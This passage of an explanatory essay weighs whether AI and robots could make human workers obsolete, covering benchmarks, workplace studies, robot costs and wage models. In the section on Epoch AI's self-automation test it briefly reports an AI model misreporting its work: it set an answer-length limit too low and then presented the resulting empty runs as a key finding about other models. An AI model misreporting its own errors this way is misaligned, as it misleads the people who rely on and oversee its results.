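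Small errors about the pace of progress also grow with the length of the forecast. If AI progresses 1.5 times as fast as a forecaster assumes, a milestone expected in 18 months arrives six months early, while one expected in ten years arrives more than three years early. The pace is likely to change over ten years, since spending on compute can't keep growing at its recent rate and AI may take over more of AI research.

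The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the specialists gave it 9%.

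## What does a job demand that a benchmark leaves out?

Hinton went wrong about radiologists by treating one part of a job as the whole job, and people can easily make the same mistake with benchmarks. A typical benchmark gives an AI model a clearly written task and all the files it needs, and the test ends when the model submits its answer. A job goes on for years, and part of the work is figuring out what needs doing.

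An AI model could get full marks in an accounting exam without being able to do a bookkeeper's job. At a building firm, closing the books each month takes perhaps a hundred small steps, and a mistake in an early one can spoil the rest. The bookkeeper has to know things nobody has written down, such as that one supplier tends to invoice twice, or that the owner wants to hear about late payments before anyone chases them. Some decisions get no quick feedback. For example, a doubtful expense claim may cause trouble only when a tax inspector asks about it two years later. The bookkeeper also learns from last month's mistakes, checks the work before it goes out and is responsible for any errors.

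### Reliability over a hundred steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. Over 100 steps, its chance falls to about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). In early 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

The 37% figure applies only if every mistake is fatal, but an agent can often notice and fix its mistakes. The table shows the chance of finishing 100 steps with no mistakes left, if the agent immediately corrects every mistake that a check catches.

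| Success per step | No check | Check catches half of mistakes | Check catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 8% | 61% |
| 98% | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time and has a good check on its work does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time without a check. Programmers have many such checks, since a faulty program often crashes or fails its tests. Bookkeepers have some, since the ledger has to match the bank statement.

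A check removes the problem only if it catches the mistake before later steps depend on it and the agent can undo the step. A payment to the wrong account, for example, is hard to reverse. The check also has to be independent of the agent. If an agent misunderstands which costs belong to which building site, it will probably approve the same mistake each time it reviews its own work.

### How quickly does success fall in ordinary office work?

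*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found only a small difference between AI models' performance on long and short office tasks. Models would do far worse on the long ones if office tasks were long chains of steps in which any mistake ruined the whole task.

Their project covers more than 10,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The researchers kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to several models from a pool of more than 40. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would find the work just good enough to use without edits. The first results are based on more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks.

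About 60% of the answers got at least a 7. The averages ranged from 47% for legal work to 73% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. When a task took people ten times as long, the share of acceptable answers fell by only about 8 percentage points, from 60% to 52%. On the same kind of logistic curve, GPT-5's success on METR's software tasks falls about six times as steeply as tasks get longer.

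A shallow slope means that models can already do some very long tasks but improve gradually at every length. In the O*NET study, models took 3.8 months to reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long, about as fast as METR's horizons have been growing. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, a year at that pace would raise the success rate for a given task length from 50% to about 86%, but Mertens and colleagues found gains of only 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

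On tasks that take people three to four hours, AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029. The last few points would take much longer, because they estimate that the failure rate halves only every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, a failure rate of 35% in mid-2025 would fall to between 1.3% and 3% by the end of 2036. A pharmacist who got one prescription in fifty wrong would lose the job, though a bookkeeper who made mistakes in the same share of tax returns might keep it.

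The researchers regard this as a fast scenario, because growth in compute may slow. Progress could still be faster than the scenario, since the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025. Raters may also have missed mistakes that would show up only when someone used the work. They would probably miss more in long answers than in short ones, which would make the slope look shallower than it is.

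### From single answers to finished projects

Paying clients usually want a finished product, and AI does much worse when it has to deliver one. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

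The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Eight months later, in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions that the new models also had stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Part of the gain may come from this scaffolding rather than the models.

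Models did much better over the same period on OpenAI's GDPval. It takes tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's without knowing which is which. GPT-5.2 had already matched the professionals on this test, yet the later GPT-5.5 matched them on only one freelance project in sixteen. Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of work, since many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or audio. GDPval tasks also provide the context at the start and require only a single product, so they leave out most of what makes the bookkeeper's month difficult.

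In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for a different reason. They think a benchmark for the best models should cover the fields where AI will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, rather than choose fields by their share of the economy. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but covering ordinary occupations is an advantage when the question is about human workers in general.

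### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which requires them to gather context and use the organisation's tools. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the criteria Epoch AI applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

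Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still describes this as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and a person would have had to find and fix each mistake. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. No check inside the experiment would have caught this, because the program ran exactly as Astra had set it up.

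In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and chose their own output over better work by people.

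The lack of any passes is less striking given that Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. The number of tasks removed each year would then measure progress better than the pass rate.

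### Judgement without quick feedback

In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

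Kinniment and colleagues tested judgement more directly in METR's November update. In one task, models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are improving even at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Every score depends on an expert's opinion, which is expensive to collect, and experts disagree.

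### How much faster do developers work with AI?

METR has also measured how AI affects people at work. In its first trial, experienced programmers did tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Models from early 2025 slowed them down by 19%, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes, though the programmers believed AI had made them faster. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the programmers knew their code far better than the AI did, including context that was never written down, and had to correct its work.

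METR's later study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, but the programmers who gain most from AI tended not to join, because the trial might forbid them to use it. Those who did join could also leave out the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI makes five of them three times as fast but doesn't speed up the others. AI then cuts the total from ten hours to six hours and 40 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5x. If the programmer keeps four of the five AI-friendly tasks out of METR's trial, the remaining six take six hours by hand and five hours and 20 minutes with AI, so METR would measure a speed-up of only about 1.1x.

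METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes other methods METR has been exploring, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Using transcripts avoids the problem of programmers who refuse to work without AI, but a transcript can't show how long a person would have taken, so someone has to estimate it.

### Checking the work and answering for it

An AI that is often wrong can still save time if its mistakes are easy to find. Suppose a tax return takes a bookkeeper four hours, and an AI drafts it in minutes and gets it right 60% of the time. If checking the draft takes an hour and the bookkeeper redoes every wrong return, the average time falls to 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 hours. If checking takes two and a half hours, because the bookkeeper has to go back to the original invoices, the average is 4.1 hours, slightly longer than without the AI.

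Difficult work tends to be slow to check. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that AI brings the biggest productivity gains on complex tasks, which also most need human oversight. Peter McCrory of Anthropic gave the example of a research overview that Claude can put together in minutes. Its value depends on whether the user knows enough to evaluate it.

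Someone also has to take responsibility for mistakes. A firm can fire a bookkeeper who files a false return, but it can't punish an AI model, so either the firm or the AI's supplier has to bear the loss. A more capable model would make that liability less expensive to accept, but wouldn't determine who should accept it. If a supplier offered to pay for any errors, as an insurer would, the firm might no longer need a person to be responsible for the return, unless the law required one.

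### What happened to jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic is an example of large-scale checking. For their October 2026 study, Wilmers and colleagues used staff records, agent activity logs, calendars, internal messages and hiring managers' scorecards. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*.

The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) reports that engineers were submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. To find out whether agents were responsible, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output rose considerably, and engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human-written code. This is better evidence than a staff survey, but the adoption dates were not random. Engineers who expected to gain the most may have started first, or engineers may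 have started just as their workload grew.

Human attention was the bottleneck in interactive sessions, where the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Even an infinitely fast agent would shorten such a session by only about a fifth. Employees partly make up for this by running several sessions at once, which one engineer compared to looking after several children who all need attention. Managing agents took up 22% of employees' work, up from 10%.

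Employees also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, Anthropic attributes this to the importance of trust and accountability between people. The company also tripled in size over the same period, which could have increased meeting time.

Junior employees made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of the technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic still hires more technical staff than before. If technical hiring had tripled along with the company, the number of junior hires would not have changed.

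In April, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Junior work is often well specified and quick to check, and agents do that kind of work best. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise. But people usually acquire judgement by doing junior work, so employers that stop hiring juniors may later run short of people who can check what agents produce.

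Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic published it shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits when other employers believe that agents have transformed its work. The finding about attention is more credible in this respect than the productivity figures, because it describes a limit on what the product can do. The study doesn't show that junior programmers are obsolete in the market sense, because it covers one employer and doesn't follow the people that employer didn't hire.

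### Are the gaps closing?

These results may mean only that AI is further behind in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gaps are closing on the same trend as the rest of AI progress. Or the gaps may come from a kind of work that current training does not prepare AI for, in which case better programming scores will do little to close them.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets that definition. But he points out that the definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He finds the model's remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

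The improvement in freelance projects is the best evidence for the first reading. If automation rates follow an S-shaped curve and the pace between the first two results continues, the best agent will reach 50% on the Remote Labor Index in early 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. The trend is weak because it rests on two results with different scaffolding, but it can soon be tested. The Claude models' rise from 65% to 82% on Epoch AI's tasks also supports this reading, if the two rounds were equally hard.

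The second reading starts from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade each attempt, and a decision that proves right or wrong two years later provides almost no training signal. OpenAI's models also scored no higher on Epoch AI's tasks in November than in October. Naam compares the same models on tests and in companies' own work, and finds that METR-style estimates of the 80% time horizon are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are still large, though much smaller than those he gets by extrapolating to the best models.

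Making models larger may not be enough to close the gap. Mertens and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones from the same period mostly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones on tasks of every length. They suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine short ones. If so, developers could still close the gap by changing how they train models, even if current training doesn't close it.

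The first reading seems more likely for work that ends in a product, because AI companies can pay professionals to grade thousands of products and train models on the grades. For decisions about what to work on, there is little evidence for either reading. Several results over the next year or two would help decide between the two readings.

| Result to watch | If the gaps are closing on the usual trend | If present training does not reach this work |
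|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | About 50% in early 2027 and 90% by the end of the year | Levels off well below 90%, with failures mostly in open-ended projects |
| Ratio of METR-style horizons to OpenAI's internal ones, for the same models | Stays near 33 or falls | Keeps growing |
| AI-designed evaluations at METR | METR's staff begin to use some | Still none of use, while software horizons grow tenfold |
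| An agent that keeps one firm's books for six months | Needs fewer corrections each month | Needs as many corrections in the sixth month as in the first |

Developers can train for a benchmark once they know what is in it, so a high score on the Remote Labor Index would be weaker evidence than success at a firm whose records no developer has seen. A building firm could run the bookkeeping test itself, but it would need a second agent to do the same work without notes from earlier months. Otherwise the firm could not tell whether the first agent improved because it had learned or because the later months were easier.

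## Could people become obsolete while machines lag at physical work?

Most of the forecasts so far leave out physical work such as plumbing, cooking and cleaning. TED-AI and LEAP's version of AGI cover only non-physical work, so either could arrive while plumbers still had jobs. Of the roughly 152 million employees the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in May 2023, about 63 million, or 41%, worked in food service, cleaning, personal care, healthcare support, farming, construction, repair, manufacturing or transport. The 63 million excludes nurses and surgeons, who also work with their hands. Human workers can't become obsolete in the occupation sense until robots can do most of this physical work too.

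### Why are hands harder than reasoning?

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight and movement, so people grasp a cup without noticing how much computation this takes. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and is conscious, so it feels difficult even when it takes little computation.

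Robots also have much less room for error when they handle objects than when they move around. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* notes that a robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. It also has to control how hard it presses, and skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world less reliably when they involve physical contact.

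Training data for physical work are also scarcer. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there was no comparable record of how people use their hands. The company Physical Intelligence trained its bedroom-tidying model on data from only about 104 homes.

### What can robots do in late 2026?

Epoch AI rated robots on 14 tasks in 2026. All three navigation tasks, such as delivering food, had reached at least pilot use with real customers. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only one, picking and placing varied items in warehouses, had reached full commercial use. Interviews with roboticists suggest that robots succeed at this more than 99% of the time. Three others, including folding laundry, worked reasonably well in the laboratory. Researchers had shown robots doing only parts of cooking a simple meal or assembling unfamiliar IKEA furniture.

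Robots can pick items in a warehouse because the company can arrange the building around them, whereas a plumber works in a different house every day. Epoch AI considers poor transfer the main obstacle to wider use of robots, meaning that they struggle to cope with new objects and places without much retraining.

Developers hope to solve this with robot foundation models, which are trained on large and varied datasets and then adapted to particular tasks. The Toyota Research Institute compared one with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The foundation model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. But developers still have to fine-tune these models for harder tasks, and the results are mostly too unreliable to sell. In one of the best commercial results so far, DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 200,000 towels at a laundry in three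 months, and 99% passed the quality check. A household's clothes vary much more in shape than towels, though.

Sales of humanoid robots are growing very quickly from a small base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). These counts are rough, since estimates for the first half of the year range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

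Few of these robots do a worker's job. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*. Another 19% or so guided visitors or helped in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined. Most of the third quarter's growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

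Self-driving cars are much further along. By September, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had opened its service to the public in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

California's regulator publishes better figures. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars still needed help from Waymo's remote staff, who assisted a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, or about once every 200 miles. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger.

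### What do forecasters expect of robots?

In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The median member of the public expected 12%. To reach the experts' figure, the share would have to double roughly every year. Waymo is growing more slowly than that in California, so most of the increase would have to come from new cities and other companies.

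Forecasts for general-purpose robots are harder to compare. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for less than $20,000 before 2030, but a robot could meet those conditions while doing most tasks badly. McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines* forecasts that most of the growth in robotics will come between 2035 and 2040. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla hopes to sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow" (Fortune, 2026).

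### What does an hour of robot work cost?

Even a capable robot makes workers obsolete in the cost sense only if it is cheaper. The basic calculation spreads the yearly cost over the hours worked:

cost per robot hour = (price / years of working life + yearly upkeep) / hours worked per year

Epoch AI gives a price of $20,000 for 1X's Neo and $130,000 for Figure's humanoid. If the Figure robot lasts four years and upkeep costs 15% of its price each year, it costs $52,000 a year. If it works 6,000 hours a year (20 hours a day for 300 days), that is $8.67 an hour. Electricity would add only a few cents an hour.

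Speed matters as much as price. Epoch AI finds that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, so the table also shows the cost of having a robot do an hour of human work if it takes four times as long.

| Price | Hours worked per year | Cost per robot hour | Cost of one person-hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 6,000 | $1.33 | $5.33 |
| $20,000 | 2,000 | $4.00 | $16.00 |
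| $130,000 | 6,000 | $8.67 | $34.67 |
| $130,000 | 2,000 | $26.00 | $104.00 |

If a warehouse worker costs an employer $25 an hour, the $130,000 robot pays for itself only if it works nearly all day and takes less than 2.9 times as long as a person. The $20,000 robot is cheaper than the worker in both rows, but no robot at that price can yet do the job reliably. Slow robots also cost more to supervise for the same amount of work. One remote helper who costs $30 an hour and watches ten robots adds $3 to each robot-hour, or $12 to each person-hour of work if the robots take four times as long as a person.

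These prices may not be sustainable either. One McKinsey consultant estimates that the parts alone for a humanoid cost six figures, so a $20,000 robot is either much simpler or sold at a loss. Running 20 hours a day is also an optimistic assumption for a walking robot. The best four-legged ones run for about two hours on a charge, so they would need frequent battery swaps.

### How long would it take to build enough of them?

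About 3.6 billion people have jobs, so one robot per ten workers means 360 million robots. If manufacturers ship about as many humanoid robots in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, they will ship about 55,000 this year. The table shows when the total built from 2026 on would reach 360 million.

| Growth in yearly output | Total reaches 360 million | Output that year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 2048 | 113 million |
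| Doubles every year | 2038 | 225 million |
| Doubles every year to 2029, then quadruples | 2034 | 451 million |
| Quadruples every year | 2033 | 901 million |

If output doubled every year, manufacturers would have built about 113 million robots by the end of 2036, or one for every 32 workers. Wear would barely change this figure, because most of the robots would be less than four years old. Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 was almost four times its count a year earlier, but manufacturers are unlikely to sustain that growth for long. The world makes roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year, and the last two rows require several times that many robots.

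With one robot for every ten workers, or 360 million robots, the amount of labour replaced would depend on the robots' speed. A robot that works 6,000 hours a year but takes four times as long as a person does 1,500 hours' worth of human work, less than one full-time job. At human speed, it would do the work of three people, and the 360 million robots could do nearly a third of the world's work. Robots that aren't humanoid count too. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, though most have little autonomy.

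### Would superhuman AI close the gap quickly?

People who expect a short lag argue that AI able to outthink engineers would design better robots, plan the factories and write the robots' software. Robots could then build more robots, a process that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls an industrial explosion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, compared with once every 28 years at 2.5% growth.

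Damon Binder starts with input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from the others. He replaces the workers with robots and compute, then calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, among other changes, and its central estimate is that the system would double every four to eight months. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, energy is the tightest limit on this growth with current technology.

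These figures describe an economy that already has capable robots and has reorganised itself to grow, so they don't show when robots will be able to fix a leak. *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that physical growth will start later than the acceleration in AI and be slower, partly because robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects a far longer wait. He argues that the technologies that reshaped the world economy, from sailing ships to shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. Waymo's history partly supports him. Google started the project in 2009, and 17 years later the service covers 14 cities. This year Waymo also had to stop using freeways for more than two months.

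Intelligence alone may not remove such delays, partly because robots need long safety tests. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a home robot seriously injures someone less than once in ten million hours, robots would have to run for about 30 million hours without a serious injury. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, would need six months, but a fleet of 100 would need 50 years. Better simulations could reduce the physical testing needed if regulators trusted them.

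People did the engineering in all of Brooks's examples, so 50 years is probably too long if AI becomes superhuman. But building mines and power plants and establishing safety records would still take time. Widespread replacement of physical workers by the end of 2036 therefore seems to require very capable AI by about 2030, followed by growth in robot production like that in the table's third row.

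### What would happen to pay for physical work?

If AI took over only cognitive work, physical work would limit how much could get done. Cheap design, planning and paperwork would make more building projects worth starting, and each would still need electricians and bricklayers. That demand would raise their pay, but competition from displaced office workers looking for the same jobs would lower it.

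Suppose an economy has 60 office workers and 40 physical workers, and total spending on physical work is shared equally among everyone who does it. If AI raises that spending by 30% and ten office workers switch to physical work, 50 people share 1.3 times the money, and pay rises by 4%. If 30 switch, 70 people share it, and pay falls by 26%. Spending would then have to rise by 75%, rather than 30%, to keep pay where it was.

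Pay would probably fall first in physical jobs that need little training, because an accountant can start delivering parcels within days but needs years to qualify as an electrician. AI could open skilled trades to more competition by guiding beginners through repairs step by step, unless licensing rules kept them out.

Drivers' experience may be an early indication of what happens when machines take over physical work as well. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that Waymo caused these declines.

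People would not be obsolete in the occupation or dispensability sense while the economy still needed them for physical work. They could still become obsolete in the market sense if so many competed for physical jobs that pay fell below the cost of living, but rising demand for the work machines can't yet do makes that less likely. This protection would last only until robots improved. Once a robot could do an hour of a cleaner's work for $9, few employers would pay a cleaner much more than $9 an hour.

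## Would human work lose its value if machines could do all of it?

People could still find work even if machines were better than them at everything, because a machine that spends an hour on one task can't spend it on another. Economists call this comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Human work would therefore keep some value, but it might not pay enough to live on.

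### A machine that is better at everything

Suppose an economy produces only tax returns and meals.

| | Returns per hour | Meals per hour | Returns given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Machines are ten times as fast as people at preparing returns and twice as fast at cooking meals. There are 100 machine-hours and 100 person-hours a day, and people want 200 meals. If machines do everything, cooking takes 50 machine-hours and the other 50 produce 500 returns. If people cook, the machines can spend all 100 hours on returns and produce 1,000. People's cooking therefore doubles the number of returns, even though people are slower than machines at both jobs.

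An hour of cooking by a person frees half a machine-hour, so an employer will pay the cook up to the price of half a machine-hour. If a machine-hour costs $60, the cook can earn up to $30 an hour. If it costs $2, the cook can earn up to $1. People have a comparative advantage in cooking in both cases. This makes hiring them worthwhile at some wage, but it doesn't set a lower limit on that wage.

A company that has the chips can start another copy of an AI model within minutes, which Ricardo's countries couldn't do with their workers. Competition should therefore push the price of a machine-hour towards the cost of chips and electricity. Epoch AI expects that the data centres now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Its upper estimate for the world is nearly 2 billion agents if they run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), while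 about 3.6 billion people have jobs.

A low wage in dollars doesn't necessarily mean poverty. When a machine-hour costs $60 and a machine-made meal costs $15, a cook who earns $30 an hour can buy two meals with an hour's pay. If the price of a machine-hour falls to $2, the meal costs 50 cents and the cook's hourly wage of $1 still buys two. The cook loses buying power only for things that machines can't make cheaply, such as land to live on.

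### Restrepo's model, step by step

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where this leads in the long run. He assumes that AGI arrives, which for him means that there is a way to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, using machinery where the work is physical. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work:

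work done = hours of human work + compute / α

α is the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's work. It may be small for arithmetic and enormous for therapy, but Restrepo assumes it is always finite.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of judges, doesn't need to expand for the economy to grow. In a July 2025 draft, he called supplementary work "accessory" and also included religious work.

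Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage. Suppose AI did everything except deliver goods. Output would grow with compute, but the number of deliveries would depend on the number of people. An extra delivery would become so valuable that someone would use compute to make it. People could still make deliveries alongside machines. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, because nothing forces up its price.

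Growth then follows compute. Before AGI, twice as much compute with the same number of workers produces less than twice the output, because the workers hold it back. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, human work is just an addition to the supply of compute. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work:

output = A × (compute + compute that would replace all human work)

A is the output from one unit of compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute, but it doesn't explode unless compute does.

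The same equation implies a cap on wages. A worker adds as much output as the compute that could replace them, so no employer will pay more than that compute costs. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cap, because their jobs would be worth automating too at a higher wage.

Labour's share of income tends to zero because the cap on total wages stays fixed while the economy grows. This can happen even if everyone keeps the same job at the same pay. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all human work, and workers together earn as much as those 100 units would. When the economy has 100 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. When it has 900 they receive 10%, and when it has 9,900 they receive 1%.

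This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers could perform 10²¹ in 2023. If replacing a worker took 10¹⁶ operations per second, replacing 3.6 billion workers would take 36,000 times the 2023 total. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, labour's maximum share would not fall to half until about 2034 and would reach 1% about five years later. More efficient AI would bring these dates forward, and slower growth in chip supply would push them back.

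The path to this end state depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually. If the limit is AI's ability, each new ability can suddenly lower some people's pay, while people doing work that machines can't yet do earn a premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees a sign of this premium in American construction, where workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other projects.

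### How fast would the cap fall?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

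If AI can do an hour of someone's work for $30 today, and this cost also falls 13-fold a year, that hour of work will cost about $2.30 in a year and about $0.18 in two. A worker who had to match that price would soon be obsolete in the market sense unless living costs fell as fast.

That calculation almost certainly exaggerates how fast the cap would fall for a whole job, because some of a job's costs don't fall with the price of compute. Suppose $20 of the $30 pays for compute and $10 pays for a person who checks the work and handles exceptions. The total falls to $11.54 after one year and $10.12 after two, but it can't go below $10 while the job needs that person. The costs of robots, permits and insurance also limit how far the total can fall.

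The 13-fold rate is also an average. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the $30 hour would still cost $1.36 after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an even wider range of estimates, from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr, who has written with Restrepo, adds that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy from investors.

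The price of compute might even rise for a time. In Restrepo's model, compute costs what it could earn in its best use. If AI could suddenly do every job, demand for chips would jump and their owners could charge more. The cap on wages would then fall only as the supply of chips grew or AI needed less compute for the same work.

For some tasks, machines are still far more expensive than people. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, cites an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. The analysis found that in many cases employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That result depends heavily on the rate, because if costs fell 13-fold a year, they would fall as much in five and a half years as in twenty years of halving.

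### Would workers be worse off than today?

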